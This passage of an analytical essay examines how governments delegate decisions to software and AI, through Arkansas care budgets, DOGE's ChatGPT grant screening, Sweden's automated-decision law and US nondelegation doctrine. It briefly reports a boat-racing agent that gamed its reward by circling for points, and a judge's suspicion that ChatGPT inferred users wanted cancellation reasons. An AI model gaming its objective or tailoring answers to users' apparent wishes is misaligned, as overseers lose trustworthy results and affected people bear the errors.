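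Even so, the notice mattered. If the department had announced that people like Dobbs might lose 24 hours of care a week, recipients could have described what those hours were for, and legislators would have had to defend the cuts or find more money.

### Instructions that cannot cover everything

The philosopher Henry Richardson argues in *Democratic Autonomy* (2002) that people revise their aims while looking for means, as they discover what each aim involves. Legislators who voted for 60 hours may change their minds on learning that Ben would go 20 hours short. They might raise the budget to 80 hours, or decide that nobody should lose more than a quarter of their care. If the software chooses a split without telling them, they never face the question. Richardson accepts that agencies will have to reason about aims and wants them to do it in public, with the people affected taking part.

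This is a serious problem for a strict division of labor, though Christiano's version can probably accommodate it. Citizens can revise their aims as often as they like, if someone tells them when two aims conflict. The system therefore has to pass information up the chain of delegation as well as instructions down it.

Economists and lawyers have found a similar difficulty in contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) starts from an ideal contract that would state what an agent earns for every action in every possible situation. Nobody can write one, because people cannot foresee everything, some facts can't be verified, and drafting costs money. Sometimes the parties leave gaps on purpose, expecting to renegotiate when they know more or to let a court fill them.

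An AI system's objective has gaps for the same reasons. Many systems learn from a reward function, a formula that scores what they do. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to drive in circles collecting points without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that mistakes in stating objectives are routine and largely unavoidable.

People fill gaps in instructions with shared norms. In one of the paper's examples, a robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock over a vase in its path. A person given the same instruction walks around the vase, because everyone understands that the job includes not breaking things. In Arkansas, an assessor recorded that an amputee had no foot problems. A nurse with discretion would not have treated this as a sign of good health, but the software could use only the answer it received.

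Today's language models have learned much of this common sense from text and would probably notice the problem with the amputee's form. That makes them better at filling gaps, but it doesn't determine which gaps they are allowed to fill. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that the boxes might contain urgently needed medical equipment, or the vase might be sacred. Even a model that knew every norm relevant to such a case could lack the authority to rank them.

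The paper also draws on research about tasks that are hard to measure. Paying teachers for their students' test scores encourages them to neglect whatever isn't tested, so a fixed salary may work better. A care system that aims to prevent hospital stays could likewise neglect other things that matter to patients. Dobbs, planning for fewer hours of care, had to weigh trips to church against a clean house, and neither would appear in hospital records.

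Both parties to a contract agreed to it and can ask to renegotiate, but Dobbs never negotiated the benefit rules with Arkansas. The closest thing recipients have to negotiation is public rulemaking.

### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

A more recent American case involved a language model. In April 2025 the federal government canceled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities, which funds scholarship. McMahon (2026) ruled the cancellations unlawful in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

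Congress had divided the work much as Christiano recommends. The agency's statute lists its purposes, one of which is to support programs that reflect the diversity of American culture, including minority cultures. Expert panels and a council of private citizens review applications, and a Senate-confirmed chair makes the decision. Chairs have followed the council's advice more than 90% of the time.

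Two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which the Trump administration created to cut spending, took over choosing which grants to cancel. The administration wanted to end support for "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI). Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE’s Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional* reports that the employees asked ChatGPT about each grant, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" They asked for a yes or no and a brief explanation, but never told the model what counted as DEI.

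A person chose the aim and the model supplied the means, but the model's interpretation of one undefined term could decide whether a scholar kept a grant. The test "relate at all" was so broad that a project could fail for serving a purpose that Congress had written into the statute. The model was also not giving independent expert advice. McMahon thought it might have inferred from the repeated requests that the employees were looking for reasons to cancel grants, according to a passage the Authors Guild quotes.

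The government argued that the cancellations carried out the new administration's priorities. An elected president may set priorities within the law, but Congress had given DOGE no power over these grants. McMahon held that the cancellations were unauthorized and violated free speech and equal protection. The court also declined to treat ChatGPT as a separate decision-maker, calling it the government's "chosen instrument", as SDNY Blog reports.

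If the agency's chair had put the same question to ChatGPT, it would have been clearer who had authority to act, but the model would still have been deciding what DEI meant. People would have made much of that choice themselves if they had given the model a definition and a few borderline examples, and had someone who knew the field review its answers.

### Returning the trade-offs to people

One remedy is to publish the weights, the numbers such as *w* that set how a system trades one aim against another. Idaho once refused to disclose its formula for care budgets, calling it a trade secret, which made the budgets almost impossible to challenge. But few recipients in Arkansas could have predicted their hours from 20 pages of rules. They would have learned more from a dozen typical cases and a forecast of how many people would lose care. If the system were a language model, its weights in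 the engineers' sense would be billions of internal numbers, and the public could not learn its priorities from them. The department would have to publish its instructions to the model and the results on test cases.

Some trade-offs are large enough that elected politicians should decide them. In 2025 Nebraska adopted an interRAI tool for people with developmental disabilities while trying to clear a decades-old waiting list. Flatwater Free Press' *Benefits slashed* reports that nearly 600 people had their funding cut, while 717 more people gained access to services. By September 2026 the number of cuts had reached almost 900, according to KFF Health News' *Nebraska Pioneers AI Program To Remove Medicaid Funding For Residents With Disabilities* (2026). These figures do not prove that the cuts paid for the new places. But a legislature could reasonably choose either to help more people with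 less money each or to protect those who already rely on care, and assessing an individual's needs cannot determine which it should choose.

Nebraska's safeguards came late. In May, Legal Aid of Nebraska announced in *Nebraskan with Disabilities Backed by Four Nonprofits Sues State* (2026) that Nicholas Bessey, whose condition had not improved, had challenged the new assessment in court. In August, the Nebraska Department of Health and Human Services (DHHS) produced its *Implementation and Use of Assessment Tools for Developmental Disability Waiver Participants Report* (2026) for the legislature. At the end of that month, the department promised an independent evaluation in *DHHS to Pursue RFP Process for interRAI Evaluation* (2026), which could have informed the decision to adopt the tool if it had been done before the rollout.

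Experts can also propose rules for legislators to ratify. People or AI systems that can do the technical work well then keep doing it, but if legislators see only one proposal, whoever drafted it has most of the power. Legislators should see several options with their consequences, such as the three ways to divide Ana's and Ben's hours. They may still prefer a vague law, since it lets them take credit for the program and blame the software for the cuts. Ratification also doesn't replace public comment, because legislators can approve an emergency rule before the people it affects have heard of it.

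Legislators cannot foresee every conflict, so the law could specify when a system must return a question to them. A department could calculate each person's hours under every reading of "need" that the law allows and count how often the results differ by more than, for example, five hours a week. If that happened often, officials would have to ask the legislature which reading it meant. Recipients would need to keep their existing hours in the meantime, which would cost money and leave less for new applicants. The legislature would have to decide in advance whether to accept that cost.

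## Sweden lets local councils delegate decisions to software

Since July 1, 2022, Swedish law has let the elected committees that run a municipality's services delegate decisions to software under the same provision that lets them delegate to people. This comes close to giving the software itself legal power. In Arkansas, officials used software to set people's hours of care, but no law gave the software such power.

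### Who can decide for a committee

Residents of a Swedish municipality elect a council, which chooses the members of the committees that run services such as schools and social care. The council can delegate many decisions to these committees. A committee normally decides by meeting and voting, which would be far too slow for everyday cases, so it can delegate those to its chair and deputy chairs, a subcommittee, a member, a substitute or an employee. Skara kommun, a municipality in western Sweden, explains in its delegation rules that the delegate fully takes the committee's place. The decision therefore counts as the committee's own, much as a British caseworker's refusal counts as the minister's.

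The politicians on a committee cannot delegate choices about the goals, direction, scope or quality of its work, or decisions about individuals that raise a question of principle or are otherwise of major importance.

Until 2022, local council committees could delegate their decision-making power only to people. State agencies could already make automated decisions under section 28 of Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act, but municipalities could automate only the steps leading up to a decision. In 2019 the Swedish Association of Local Authorities and Regions complained to the government that its members could not make full use of the available technology.

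The municipality of Sundsvall had reached this limit. Upper secondary students there can get a bus card if they live far enough from school. Software already checked the distance for each applicant, but an official then had to open every case and make the decision (Sundsvalls kommun, 2022). If the official only confirmed the software's result, this step satisfied the law but added little human judgment.

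### The government's bill

The Swedish government's bill 2021/22:125, *Val och beslut i kommuner och regioner* (2022), added an "automated decision function" to the list of permitted recipients of delegated decisions. The term covers any identifiable piece of software that makes decisions possible without an official taking an active part in the individual case. It can be a separate program or a feature of a case-management system, and the definition does not exclude systems that learn from data.

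The government acknowledged that no human would receive the delegated power. It could have created a new type of decision for municipalities, but it preferred to fit software into a system that committees already knew. The existing limits on delegation and the rules on records and responsibility would then apply to software too.

Software also faces four limits that do not apply to human delegates, and two of them depend on how people can challenge a decision. In an ordinary administrative appeal, a court normally considers whether the decision was lawful and appropriate, and can replace it. In a legality review, the court considers little except whether the decision was lawful, and can cancel it but not replace it.

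| Decisions a committee cannot delegate to software | Reason |
|---|---|
| Those that people challenge through legality review | People lack some procedural rights, and the court cannot substitute a better decision |
| Those that nobody can appeal, such as resident parking permits | No court can correct a mistake |
| Public procurement | Procurement law has its own procedures, so the usual protections do not fully apply |
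| Systems in which people choose among approved providers, for example of care | Mostly the same reason as for procurement |

These exceptions follow from EU data protection law. It restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, unless national law permits them and protects the people concerned. The government considered the Administrative Procedure Act sufficient protection because it lets people see their file, respond to the evidence, have mistakes corrected and appeal. Lund University's law faculty pointed out that others had questioned this. In a student thesis on social insurance, *Automatiserat beslutsfattande inom offentlig förvaltning*, Hentschel Lund (2024) also concluded that Swedish law is more permissive of automated decisions than the EU rules prescribe.

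Other laws limit the power further. Software may not make a decision that a statute reserves for a particular official, such as a school principal. A committee must still give people reasons specific to their case, and it may not automate assessments that software cannot make. The government thought automation could suit cases with clear rules and facts supplied by the applicant, and gave distance as an example of a suitable condition.

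The committee remains responsible for every decision the software makes. Before delegating, it has to check that automation is lawful and assess the risks. Afterward it has to monitor the system and keep staff who can correct mistakes and handle cases the software cannot process. The committee can take back a single case before the software decides it, or withdraw the whole power at any time. Because the staff stay in place, this power is easier to take back than one that depends on a supplier the state cannot replace.

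### Should the council have to agree?

Most organizations the government consulted supported the proposal or had no objection. Piteå, a northern municipality, saw local governments' long experience of delegation as an advantage. The Parliamentary Ombudsmen, who supervise public authorities, also supported the change but expected difficult choices about which cases were suitable.

A center for local government studies at Linköping University opposed the proposal. It argued that delegating to software is fundamentally different from delegating to a person, so the full council should make that choice. It also argued that the proposal did too little to ensure documentation and openness. Akademikerförbundet SSR, a trade union, wanted rules on when AI was unsuitable and a way to show people the logic behind a decision. Mathematicians at Uppsala University asked for public source code. The legal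 organization Centrum för rättvisa wanted municipalities to tell people when software had decided their case and to reconsider the decision on request.

The government replied that councils could debate automation when they set guidelines and budgets for their committees. It declined to add new rules on openness because these would concern automated decisions throughout the public sector, not just in municipalities.

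The center-right Moderate Party took up several of the objections in motion 2021/22:4458. It wanted committees to get the council's approval before delegating decisions to software, the source code to be public, and the people affected to be notified. The majority of Parliament's Constitution Committee rejected the motion in the committee's report *Val och beslut i kommuner och regioner*, arguing that the government's version was uniform and easy to apply. The committee's four Moderate members, led by Karin Enström, dissented in a reservation, arguing that council approval would make the decisions more legitimate and make it easier to hold someone to account. They also pointed out that committees already needed the council's permission to let members attend meetings remotely.

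Parliament sided with the majority. A committee could therefore hand over a thousand decisions a year to a program without a council vote, even though the council had to vote before a committee member could join a meeting from home.

A defender of the law could reply that a committee can also give those thousand decisions to a new employee without asking the council. Committee members are politicians too, and a second vote would add little if councilors saw only the line "automated decision function". Publishing the code and telling applicants when software decides their case would probably have done more good. Someone who knows that software refused their application, and can find out which rule it used, can much more easily discover a mistake that also affects other people.

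### A thousand bus cards a year

Sundsvall was ready to use software to make decisions on July 1, the day the law took effect. According to Sundsvalls kommun's *Snabbare och bättre service med automatiserade beslut* (2022), the software would decide about 1,000 bus-card applications a year, and would also decide applications for special school meals from August. Marcus Matteby, the chief information officer, said the municipality had approved the project only in January. Mikael Nordlander, who was responsible for automation, called the technical changes small. Staff interviewed students about possible risks and found that the students were generally positive, though some would have preferred to have the card on their phones.

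The municipality started with a fairly simple scheme. Younger children have a separate school transport scheme, in which it also has to consider whether the route is dangerous or the child has a disability. Software had already sped up that scheme without making the final decisions. Sundsvalls kommun (2021) reported that an application that took at least a week on paper could now take a day. Much of the time saved may therefore come from automating the preparation, which was lawful before the reform.

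Sundsvalls kommun's *En hållbar digital utveckling* describes the council's part in the municipality's digital plans, and Sundsvalls kommun's *Elevresor* sets out the current bus-card rules. Together with the announcement, they show how the work was divided:

| Who | What they decided |
|---|---|
| Parliament | Municipalities must cover upper secondary students' daily travel if the journey is at least 6 kilometers; committees may delegate some decisions to software |
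| Sundsvall's voters | Who sits on the council |
| The council | A general digital strategy, adopted in the summer of 2022 |
| The children and education committee | Whether to delegate; the municipality was still reviewing its list of delegations when it announced the change |
| The school director | The detailed bus-card rules, in the version of May 7, 2024 |
| Automation staff | How the software carries out the rules |
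| The software | Each application |

The software's role appears mechanical. Sundsvalls kommun's *Checklista för bedömning av automatiserat beslutsfattande* advises staff that a committee does not need to delegate decisions that leave no room for independent judgment. One example is a benefit that depends on the distance between home and school.

But someone has to decide what counts as home. *HFD 2023 Ref 4* (2023), a ruling by Sweden's highest administrative court (Högsta förvaltningsdomstolen), concerned a case from Uppsala that did not involve software. A 16-year-old lived alternately with each of her parents. One home was more than 6 kilometers from her school, but she was registered at the other, which was closer. Uppsala's rules counted only the registered address, so the municipality refused to pay.

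The first court ruled for the parents, but the appeal court ruled for Uppsala, with one judge dissenting. In January 2023 the highest court decided that a student under 18 who lives alternately with both parents has two homes, and that the municipality's duty covers travel from either one.

Judges disagreed about the meaning of a word, but a programmer might settle it in an afternoon by connecting the software to the population register. Uppsala's officials could apply the unlawful rule without a computer, but a program would apply it to every such student without flagging cases that looked odd. Sundsvall's current rules count both homes for students under 18, as long as both are in the municipality.

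A month after Sundsvall's launch, a change that Parliament had already made to the conditions for travel support took effect. *Lag om ändring i lagen (1991:1110) om kommunernas skyldighet att svara för* (Svensk författningssamling, 2022) gives students who are too young for the state study grant but meet its other conditions the same right to travel support as students who qualify for the grant. Sundsvall's 2024 rules still require students to be entitled to study aid and leave out this exception, so a family reading them could not tell how the software would treat a student who started upper secondary school early.

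The Uppsala case raises another difficulty for Sundsvall. The courts handled it as a legality review, and committees cannot delegate decisions to software if people have to challenge them that way. If decisions about Sundsvall's bus cards must be challenged the same way, the municipality could not base its first automated decisions on the new power to delegate. It could argue that it didn't need to delegate because its checklist left nothing to decide, but that would mean whoever defined "home" had made the decision.

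### What Finland and Germany require

Finland added rules on automated decisions to its Administrative Procedure Act in May 2023. In 2019 a deputy parliamentary ombudsman had criticized the tax administration for making such decisions without a clear legal basis or clear responsibility among its officials. Section 53e of the Act now lets an authority automate a case if nothing in it requires individual judgment, or if an official has already made that judgment. The software must follow processing rules that a person wrote in advance based on the law. This requirement excludes systems that learn their decision rules from data.

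A companion law on information management requires a Finnish authority to document these rules and make a formal decision before it starts using the system. The authority must tell people when it has decided their case automatically, a requirement the Moderates wanted in Sweden. Anyone whose application the software refuses must be able to ask for a free review.

Germany has had a stricter general rule since 2017. Under section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may fully automate a decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An authority has discretion when the law lets it choose what to do, for example when it "may" close a restaurant that breaks hygiene rules. It has a margin of assessment when courts largely accept its judgment of whether a condition is met, as they do when examiners judge the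 quality of an answer.

| | Swedish municipalities | Finland | Germany, section 35a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who allows automation | The responsible committee | The authority, under a general law | Lawmakers, for particular kinds of decision |
| Individual judgment | Allowed if the software can make the assessment the law requires | An official must make it | Excluded |
| Type of software | Any | Only software that follows rules written by people | Any |
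| Legal position of the software | Recipient of delegated power | Tool of the authority | Tool of the authority |

Germany's requirement for legal permission gives lawmakers a chance to object before an authority automates anything, in keeping with the constitutional rule that parliament must settle essential matters. But it covers less than it seems to, because tax and social security offices make huge numbers of decisions under separate laws, which allow automation without repeating the ban on automating discretionary decisions.

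None of the three designs would reliably have prevented Uppsala's mistake. Courts can fully review how officials interpret the legal term "home", so officials have no discretion over it, and Germany's section 35a would not have stopped software from applying it. But section 24 of the same Act requires authorities that use automation to consider relevant facts that a person reports and the automated process would miss. If the girl's parents had mentioned her second home, someone would have had to take it into account. In Finland, an official could have written the wrong definition into the processing rules in good faith, but a court or journalist could at least have used the documented rules to find where the mistake came from.

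### The people behind the software

Sweden's reform repairs part of the chain of democratic authorization. It replaced a human approval that may have been a formality with an open delegation of power to software, and it made an elected committee answerable for the results. The committee cannot blame the software, because the software's decisions count as the committee's own. Other municipalities have adopted the arrangement. For example, the education committee of Linköpings kommun (2025) lists an automated decision function, alongside employees, as a possible recipient of its power.

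Software cannot do what the law expects of a delegate. An employee with delegated power can ask the committee what a rule means, refuse an unlawful instruction or be dismissed for ignoring a lawful one. When the delegate is a program, these responsibilities have to fall on the people who set it up, but the Swedish statute does not require the delegation to name them. Formally, the committee delegates the power directly to the software, but in Sundsvall the school director and the automation staff act as intermediaries, and their choices decide a whole group of cases at once.

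Sundsvall deserves credit for publishing the software's source code, which it didn't have to do. The code makes some of this visible to people who can read it, but a parent would learn more from a sentence stating which addresses count as home and who approved that definition.

Britain's *Social Security Act 1998* makes an officer responsible for the computer, so a claimant or a court at least has someone to ask. Swedish committees could do the same without a new statute. The list of delegations could name the official responsible for the software next to the words "automated decision function", along with the date of the rules the software applies and the cases that must go to a person. The committee could also vote on the few definitions that determine who gets a free bus card.

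## What American law forbids Congress to delegate

Sweden's parliament needed only an ordinary statute to let committees delegate decisions to software. The United States Congress may have less freedom, because the Constitution gives it "all" federal legislative powers and courts infer that it may not delegate them, much as Locke had argued about legislatures in general. This nondelegation doctrine is an example of a nondelegation principle, a rule that a legislature may not delegate certain choices, or may do so only with sufficient guidance.

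American courts almost never enforce the nondelegation doctrine. A Harvard Law Review comment, *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025), calls it "remarkably lax". In the case the comment discusses, *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court declined by six votes to three to make the doctrine stricter. The dispute was about a private company that helps calculate a charge on phone bills, so the ruling gives some idea of how courts might treat an AI system that did similar work.

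### The intelligible principle

The modern test comes from *J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928), a case about import duties. Congress had set the duties and let the President raise or lower them by up to half to offset differences between American and foreign production costs. Chief Justice Taft wrote that Congress may grant such a power if it lays down an "intelligible principle" for the recipient to follow.

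In later cases, judges looked for a general policy and for boundaries clear enough that courts and the public could tell whether an agency had followed them. They expect Congress to give more guidance when it delegates more power, so it has to give more to an agency whose rules affect the whole economy than to one that defines a technical term for grain stores.

Only two statutes have ever failed, both in 1935:

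| What Congress authorized | Guidance it gave | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The President may ban shipments of petroleum products (*Panama Refining*) | None on whether, when or how | Struck down |
| The President may approve "codes of fair competition" for any industry (*Schechter Poultry*) | General aims, such as expanding the economy | Struck down |
| An agency sets air quality standards | The level "requisite to protect the public health" | Upheld |
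| An agency sets prices for natural gas | "Just and reasonable" | Upheld |
| An agency regulates broadcasting | The "public interest" | Upheld |

The phrases in the last three rows are vague on their own, but judges narrow their meaning by reading them with the rest of each statute. Under the two statutes that failed, it would have been very hard to show that the President had disobeyed Congress, because Congress had asked for so little.

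### Coal companies that governed their rivals

A separate rule limits delegation to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let certain coal producers set maximum hours and minimum wages for the rest of the industry. The Court called this "delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the producers' interests often conflicted with those of the people they would govern.

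Congress then passed a new law under which boards of coal companies could only propose minimum prices, and a government agency could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld this arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite* (1940) because the boards worked under the agency's authority. A private body may therefore advise the government on a rule but may not make the rule itself.

In a separate opinion in the phone case, Justice Jackson doubted that this rule has a sound basis. Nothing in the text of the Constitution appears to forbid all private delegation, and recent scholarship finds little support for a ban in history or precedent. If Jackson is right, someone who objected to a company's power over them would have to rely on other protections, such as due process.

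### A charge that Congress never set

Under a 1996 law, telecommunications companies pay into the Universal Service Fund. The fund subsidizes phone and internet services for rural areas, people on low incomes, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Each quarter the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the industry, sets the rate that companies pay:

rate = the fund's projected expenses ÷ the companies' projected revenue

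If the fund expects to spend $2 billion and the companies expect revenue of $8 billion, the rate is 25%. A company expecting revenue of $100 million then owes $25 million. Companies may pass this cost on to their customers.

A private nonprofit, the Universal Service Administrative Company, estimates the expenses and adds up the companies' revenue forecasts. An association of telecommunications companies owns it. Most of its directors represent the industry or groups that benefit from the subsidies, such as schools and libraries.

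Consumers' Research, another nonprofit, objected to the rate of 25.2% for early 2022 and asked the FCC to set it at zero. It argued that Congress had given its taxing power to the FCC, which had then given it to a private company. A federal appeals court ruled that the two steps together were unconstitutional but did not decide whether either one was on its own.

Justice Kagan, who wrote the Supreme Court's majority opinion, found nothing wrong with either step. Congress had told the FCC to collect a "sufficient" amount, which rules out collecting too much as well as too little. A friend asked to order sufficient food for five people would not be following instructions if they ordered 500 pizzas. Congress had also limited what the money could pay for. On Kagan's reading, a service has to be essential, affordable and already used by a substantial majority of households.

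Consumers' Research wanted Congress to set a rate or a maximum amount. Kagan replied that a limit of $5 trillion would meet this demand without restraining anyone, while a law that set strict limits in words but not in numbers would not meet it.

The majority accepted the private company's role because the FCC appoints its board, approves its budget and writes the rules it applies. The company may not make policy and must ask the FCC what to do when a rule is unclear. Anyone who objects to one of its actions can have the FCC consider the matter afresh.

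Kagan also rejected the appeals court's view that two lawful delegations can combine into an unlawful one. One rule stops agencies from legislating and another stops private bodies from governing, so an arrangement that breaks neither is lawful. Her reasoning is legally sound, but the appeals court had some reason to worry, because small biases at each link in a chain of delegation can add up.

Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, dissented. They regarded the charge as a tax, and said the Court had never let an agency impose a domestic tax unless Congress had set the rate, though they allowed that a limit on the total might sometimes be enough. The rate had risen from less than 4% in 1998 to almost 37% in 2025 without any new vote in Congress, partly because the phone revenue on which companies pay had shrunk. But Gorsuch calculated that the fund's spending had also nearly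 doubled since 1998, after adjusting for inflation. Kagan started from 1999, when all the programs were running, and found that the amount collected had grown only from $7.4 billion to $8.4 billion in 2024 dollars.

Gorsuch's other complaint, that the majority rewrote the law in order to save it, is harder to answer. The FCC had said since 1997 that it had to consider each of the statute's criteria for a service, but that a service did not have to meet them all. The majority decided that the main criteria were mandatory, as the government's lawyer had also said in court. If Gorsuch is right, judges supplied some of the guidance that was supposed to come from Congress.

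### When silence counts as approval

The FCC has 14 days to change a rate after publishing it. If it does nothing, the rate is "deemed approved" and takes effect. The 25.2% rate took effect this way when the FCC took no action on the objection from Consumers' Research.

Consumers' Research argued that the private company's figures could therefore become law without any real decision by the FCC. Kagan answered that the FCC makes its decision before the 14 days begin, and its silence during them leaves that decision in place. The company submits its estimate of expenses at least 60 days before the quarter starts, and the revenue figures at least 30 days before. The FCC reviews these figures, changes them if necessary, sets the rate and publishes it, which starts the 14 days.

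Consumers' Research also called the earlier review a rubber stamp. In Kagan's view, how often the FCC disagrees with the company makes no legal difference, as long as the company's figures need the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given", to take effect. A high approval rate is also hard to interpret. Former FCC commissioners told the Court that the company shares its projections informally before submitting them, so the company and the agency may settle their differences in private. The company's task may also be so narrow that there is little to dispute.

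Government departments that use AI face the same issue. In one design, an official reviews each recommendation before it takes effect. In another, the recommendation takes effect unless an official intervenes by a deadline. Kagan's answer about the 14 days supports only the first design, because in the second a recommendation can take effect without anyone deciding anything. But her answer about rubber stamps would also protect an official who approved every AI recommendation without really reviewing it.

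The FCC approves four rates a year and has weeks to consider each. A caseworker who has to approve 200 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. The private company also has to ask the FCC about gaps in the rules, whereas an AI system may fill them without notifying anyone.

Departments could test whether their officials are reviewing the AI's work by secretly adding 100 recommendations with known errors to the officials' caseload. If officials catch 90 of them, a high approval rate for the AI's other recommendations probably means that the AI works well. If they catch five, the AI is in effect making the decisions, even if the law treats them as the officials' own. The Supreme Court's reasoning does not require such a test, but a legislature could.

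### Can a formula be a principle?

Coglianese and Lehr argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that Congress could lawfully authorize agencies to make rules by machine learning. Such a system needs an objective function, a formula that scores possible results. Coglianese and Lehr reasoned that if courts accept "the public interest" as an intelligible principle, they should also accept a goal stated in precise, measurable terms.

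One example is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates safety at work. Programmers would write several possible rules and build a simulation of the employers who would have to follow them. The simulated employers would learn which response to each rule earned them the most profit. A simulated regulator would then pick the rule that scored best on an objective that the real OSHA had chosen.

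Coglianese and Lehr do not think *Carter Coal* prevents officials from using software, because software has no business interests of its own and officials can choose its objective, reject its results or switch it off. They compare it to a thermometer that food inspectors use to find the best temperature for storing fish. They also cite a case in which a court allowed the FCC to rely on a private company, Arbitron, to measure radio audiences, because the FCC still decided what served the public interest.

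As a prediction of what courts would do, this is convincing, and the 2025 ruling makes it more so. But a system can pass such a lenient test and still leave Congress with little control over the result. Suppose Congress tells OSHA to reduce injuries "where the benefits justify the costs", and the software compares two rules. Rule A prevents 40 injuries a year and costs employers $10 million. Rule B prevents 60 injuries and costs $30 million. The software scores each rule as

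*v* × (injuries prevented) − cost,

where *v* is the value, in dollars, of preventing one injury.

| Value of preventing one injury | Score of rule A | Score of rule B | Software picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.8 million | $22 million | $18 million | A |
| $1.2 million | $38 million | $42 million | B |

Rule B prevents 20 more injuries than rule A for an extra $20 million, so it is the better choice only if *v* is above $1 million. If neither Congress nor OSHA sets *v*, and the software's default is $0.8 million, the vendor has chosen rule A. A court could still find an intelligible principle in the statute.

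The training data can change the result even if Congress sets *v* at $1.2 million. Suppose the 20 additional injuries happen mostly in workplaces where people are afraid to report them, so the records include only half. The software will then estimate that rule B prevents 50 injuries and give it a score of $30 million. Rule A will win, even though the objective hasn't changed and rule B would serve it better.

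The comparison with a thermometer therefore works only for simple measurements. Everyone agrees on what a thermometer measures, and a second thermometer can show whether the first is faulty. The concern behind *Carter Coal* also applies if the vendor sells products to the employers that OSHA regulates, because the vendor has business interests. OSHA could largely avoid these problems by setting *v* itself, checking the data and making the vendor disclose every default.

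Coglianese and Lehr also assumed that algorithms could not write rules from scratch, so people would always supply the options. Language models can now draft entire rules, and an official who only signs the result may never see the alternatives.

Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, went further and suggested that responsible use of machine learning might make agencies more expert and more democratically accountable. This is possible, because people could argue about a published value of *v* more easily than about the judgment of an official who never states one. But agencies would have to publish the values that matter, and the nondelegation doctrine does not require them to.

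### Would a stricter rule help voters?

Gorsuch thinks it would. If Congress had to set a limit on the phone charge, even an absurd one of $5 trillion, each member would have to explain to voters where they stood on it. Members would set a sensible limit to avoid having to defend an absurd one. *As Far as Reasonably Practicable*, from the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, likewise connects the doctrine to citizens' ability to hold their representatives to account. *Revitalizing the Nondelegation Doctrine*, also from the Federalist Society, describes critics' complaint that Congress gives work to unelected officials to avoid taking responsibility for hard choices.

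But a legislature that delegates has also made a choice, and voters elected the people who made it. Kagan points out that if the 1996 law had listed the services to subsidize, the fund might still be paying for a landline in every home. Justice Kavanaugh, who agreed with the majority, notes that Congress has delegated since its first year, 1789, when it provided pensions for wounded soldiers under whatever regulations the President chose to make. Jackson thinks judges should be slow to find limits on Congress that the Constitution does not state. Waldron's argument also supports such restraint, because a court that strikes down a delegation overrules the people's elected representatives.

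Kavanaugh is more concerned with who receives delegated power than with how much Congress delegates. Voters can hold a President responsible for what executive agencies do, but they have nobody to blame for a bad decision by an agency whose head the President cannot freely dismiss. He suggests that such agencies might need Congress's approval for their rules. By the same reasoning, an AI system would be acceptable if it worked under an official whom the President could overrule or dismiss, but much harder to accept if the government could not change or replace it.

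The best argument for a stricter doctrine may be that delegated power is hard to recover. If the President agrees, a simple majority in both houses can give the President a power. To take it back, Congress has to pass another law, which the President can veto, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Voters may therefore elect a majority to end the arrangement and find that it can't. Congress could solve this without the courts by giving each major delegation an expiry date. It would then have to vote again to keep an AI system in charge of anything important.

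Courts can also limit delegation by reading statutes narrowly. Under the major questions doctrine, they presume that Congress has not let the executive make rules of great economic and political significance unless it has clearly said so. The U.S. Supreme Court considered the doctrine in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), a challenge to tariffs that President Trump had imposed under an emergency law that lets the President "regulate" imports. In February 2026 the Justices ruled six to three that this law does not authorize tariffs. By then the government had collected more than $200 billion, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026).

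Even so, the decision left the major questions doctrine weaker. TechNews' *Supreme Court overturns Trump IEEPA tariffs* reports that only Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined the part of the opinion that relied on the doctrine. The other three Justices in the majority reached the same result by ordinary statutory interpretation. Justice Kavanaugh, who had written in 2025 that the Court does not apply the doctrine to foreign policy, dissented. The Regulatory Review concludes that the doctrine now "appears more tenuous". E&E News' *Supreme Court wields doctrine that killed Obama climate rule against Trump tariffs* reports that Gorsuch defended the doctrine and warned that a ruling for Trump could have let a future Democratic president put tariffs on gasoline cars to fight climate change.

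The major questions doctrine could still stop an agency from using an old, vague statute to hand a whole field of regulation to AI. It would not stop Congress from clearly authorizing the same thing. In the phone case, Gorsuch acknowledged this about delegation in general. The doctrine may also miss gradual changes, because no single benefit decision is a major question, even if an AI system's decisions together affect as many people as a tariff does.

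### What a German parliament must settle itself

German courts hold that parliament must itself settle matters essential to people's fundamental rights. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023) applies this rule to police software. In 2017 the state of Hesse bought Gotham, a program from the American company Palantir that let the police search and link previously separate databases. The state's parliament passed a law to cover it the following year. By the end of 2022, 2,099 people had access to the program, and the police used it in about 14,000 cases a year. Hamburg passed a very similar law but had not yet used it.

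The Court found part of each law unconstitutional. These provisions let the police analyze personal data as a precaution against serious crimes, without requiring enough evidence of a specific danger. About 12,000 of Hesse's 14,000 yearly cases fell under this power. The Court declared Hamburg's provision void and let Hesse keep using its provision for a few months under strict conditions. Both provisions failed because they let the police intrude on privacy too easily, not because the parliaments had delegated too much.

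But the Court also said that a parliament may share the work of writing rules for such software. The parliament itself must set the basic limits on which data the police may use and which methods of analysis the software may apply. It may leave organizational and technical details to the authorities, but it must then ensure that they write general criteria for individual cases, keep reliable records and publish what they decide.

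The German requirement addresses the problem with AI much more directly than the American test does. In the OSHA example, an American court could be satisfied with the goal of reducing injuries where the benefits justify the costs. A German court reviewing police software would also want to know whether parliament had limited the data and the methods, where vendors often make hidden choices. But the German requirement applies only to serious intrusions on fundamental rights, so it would not cover every technical setting.

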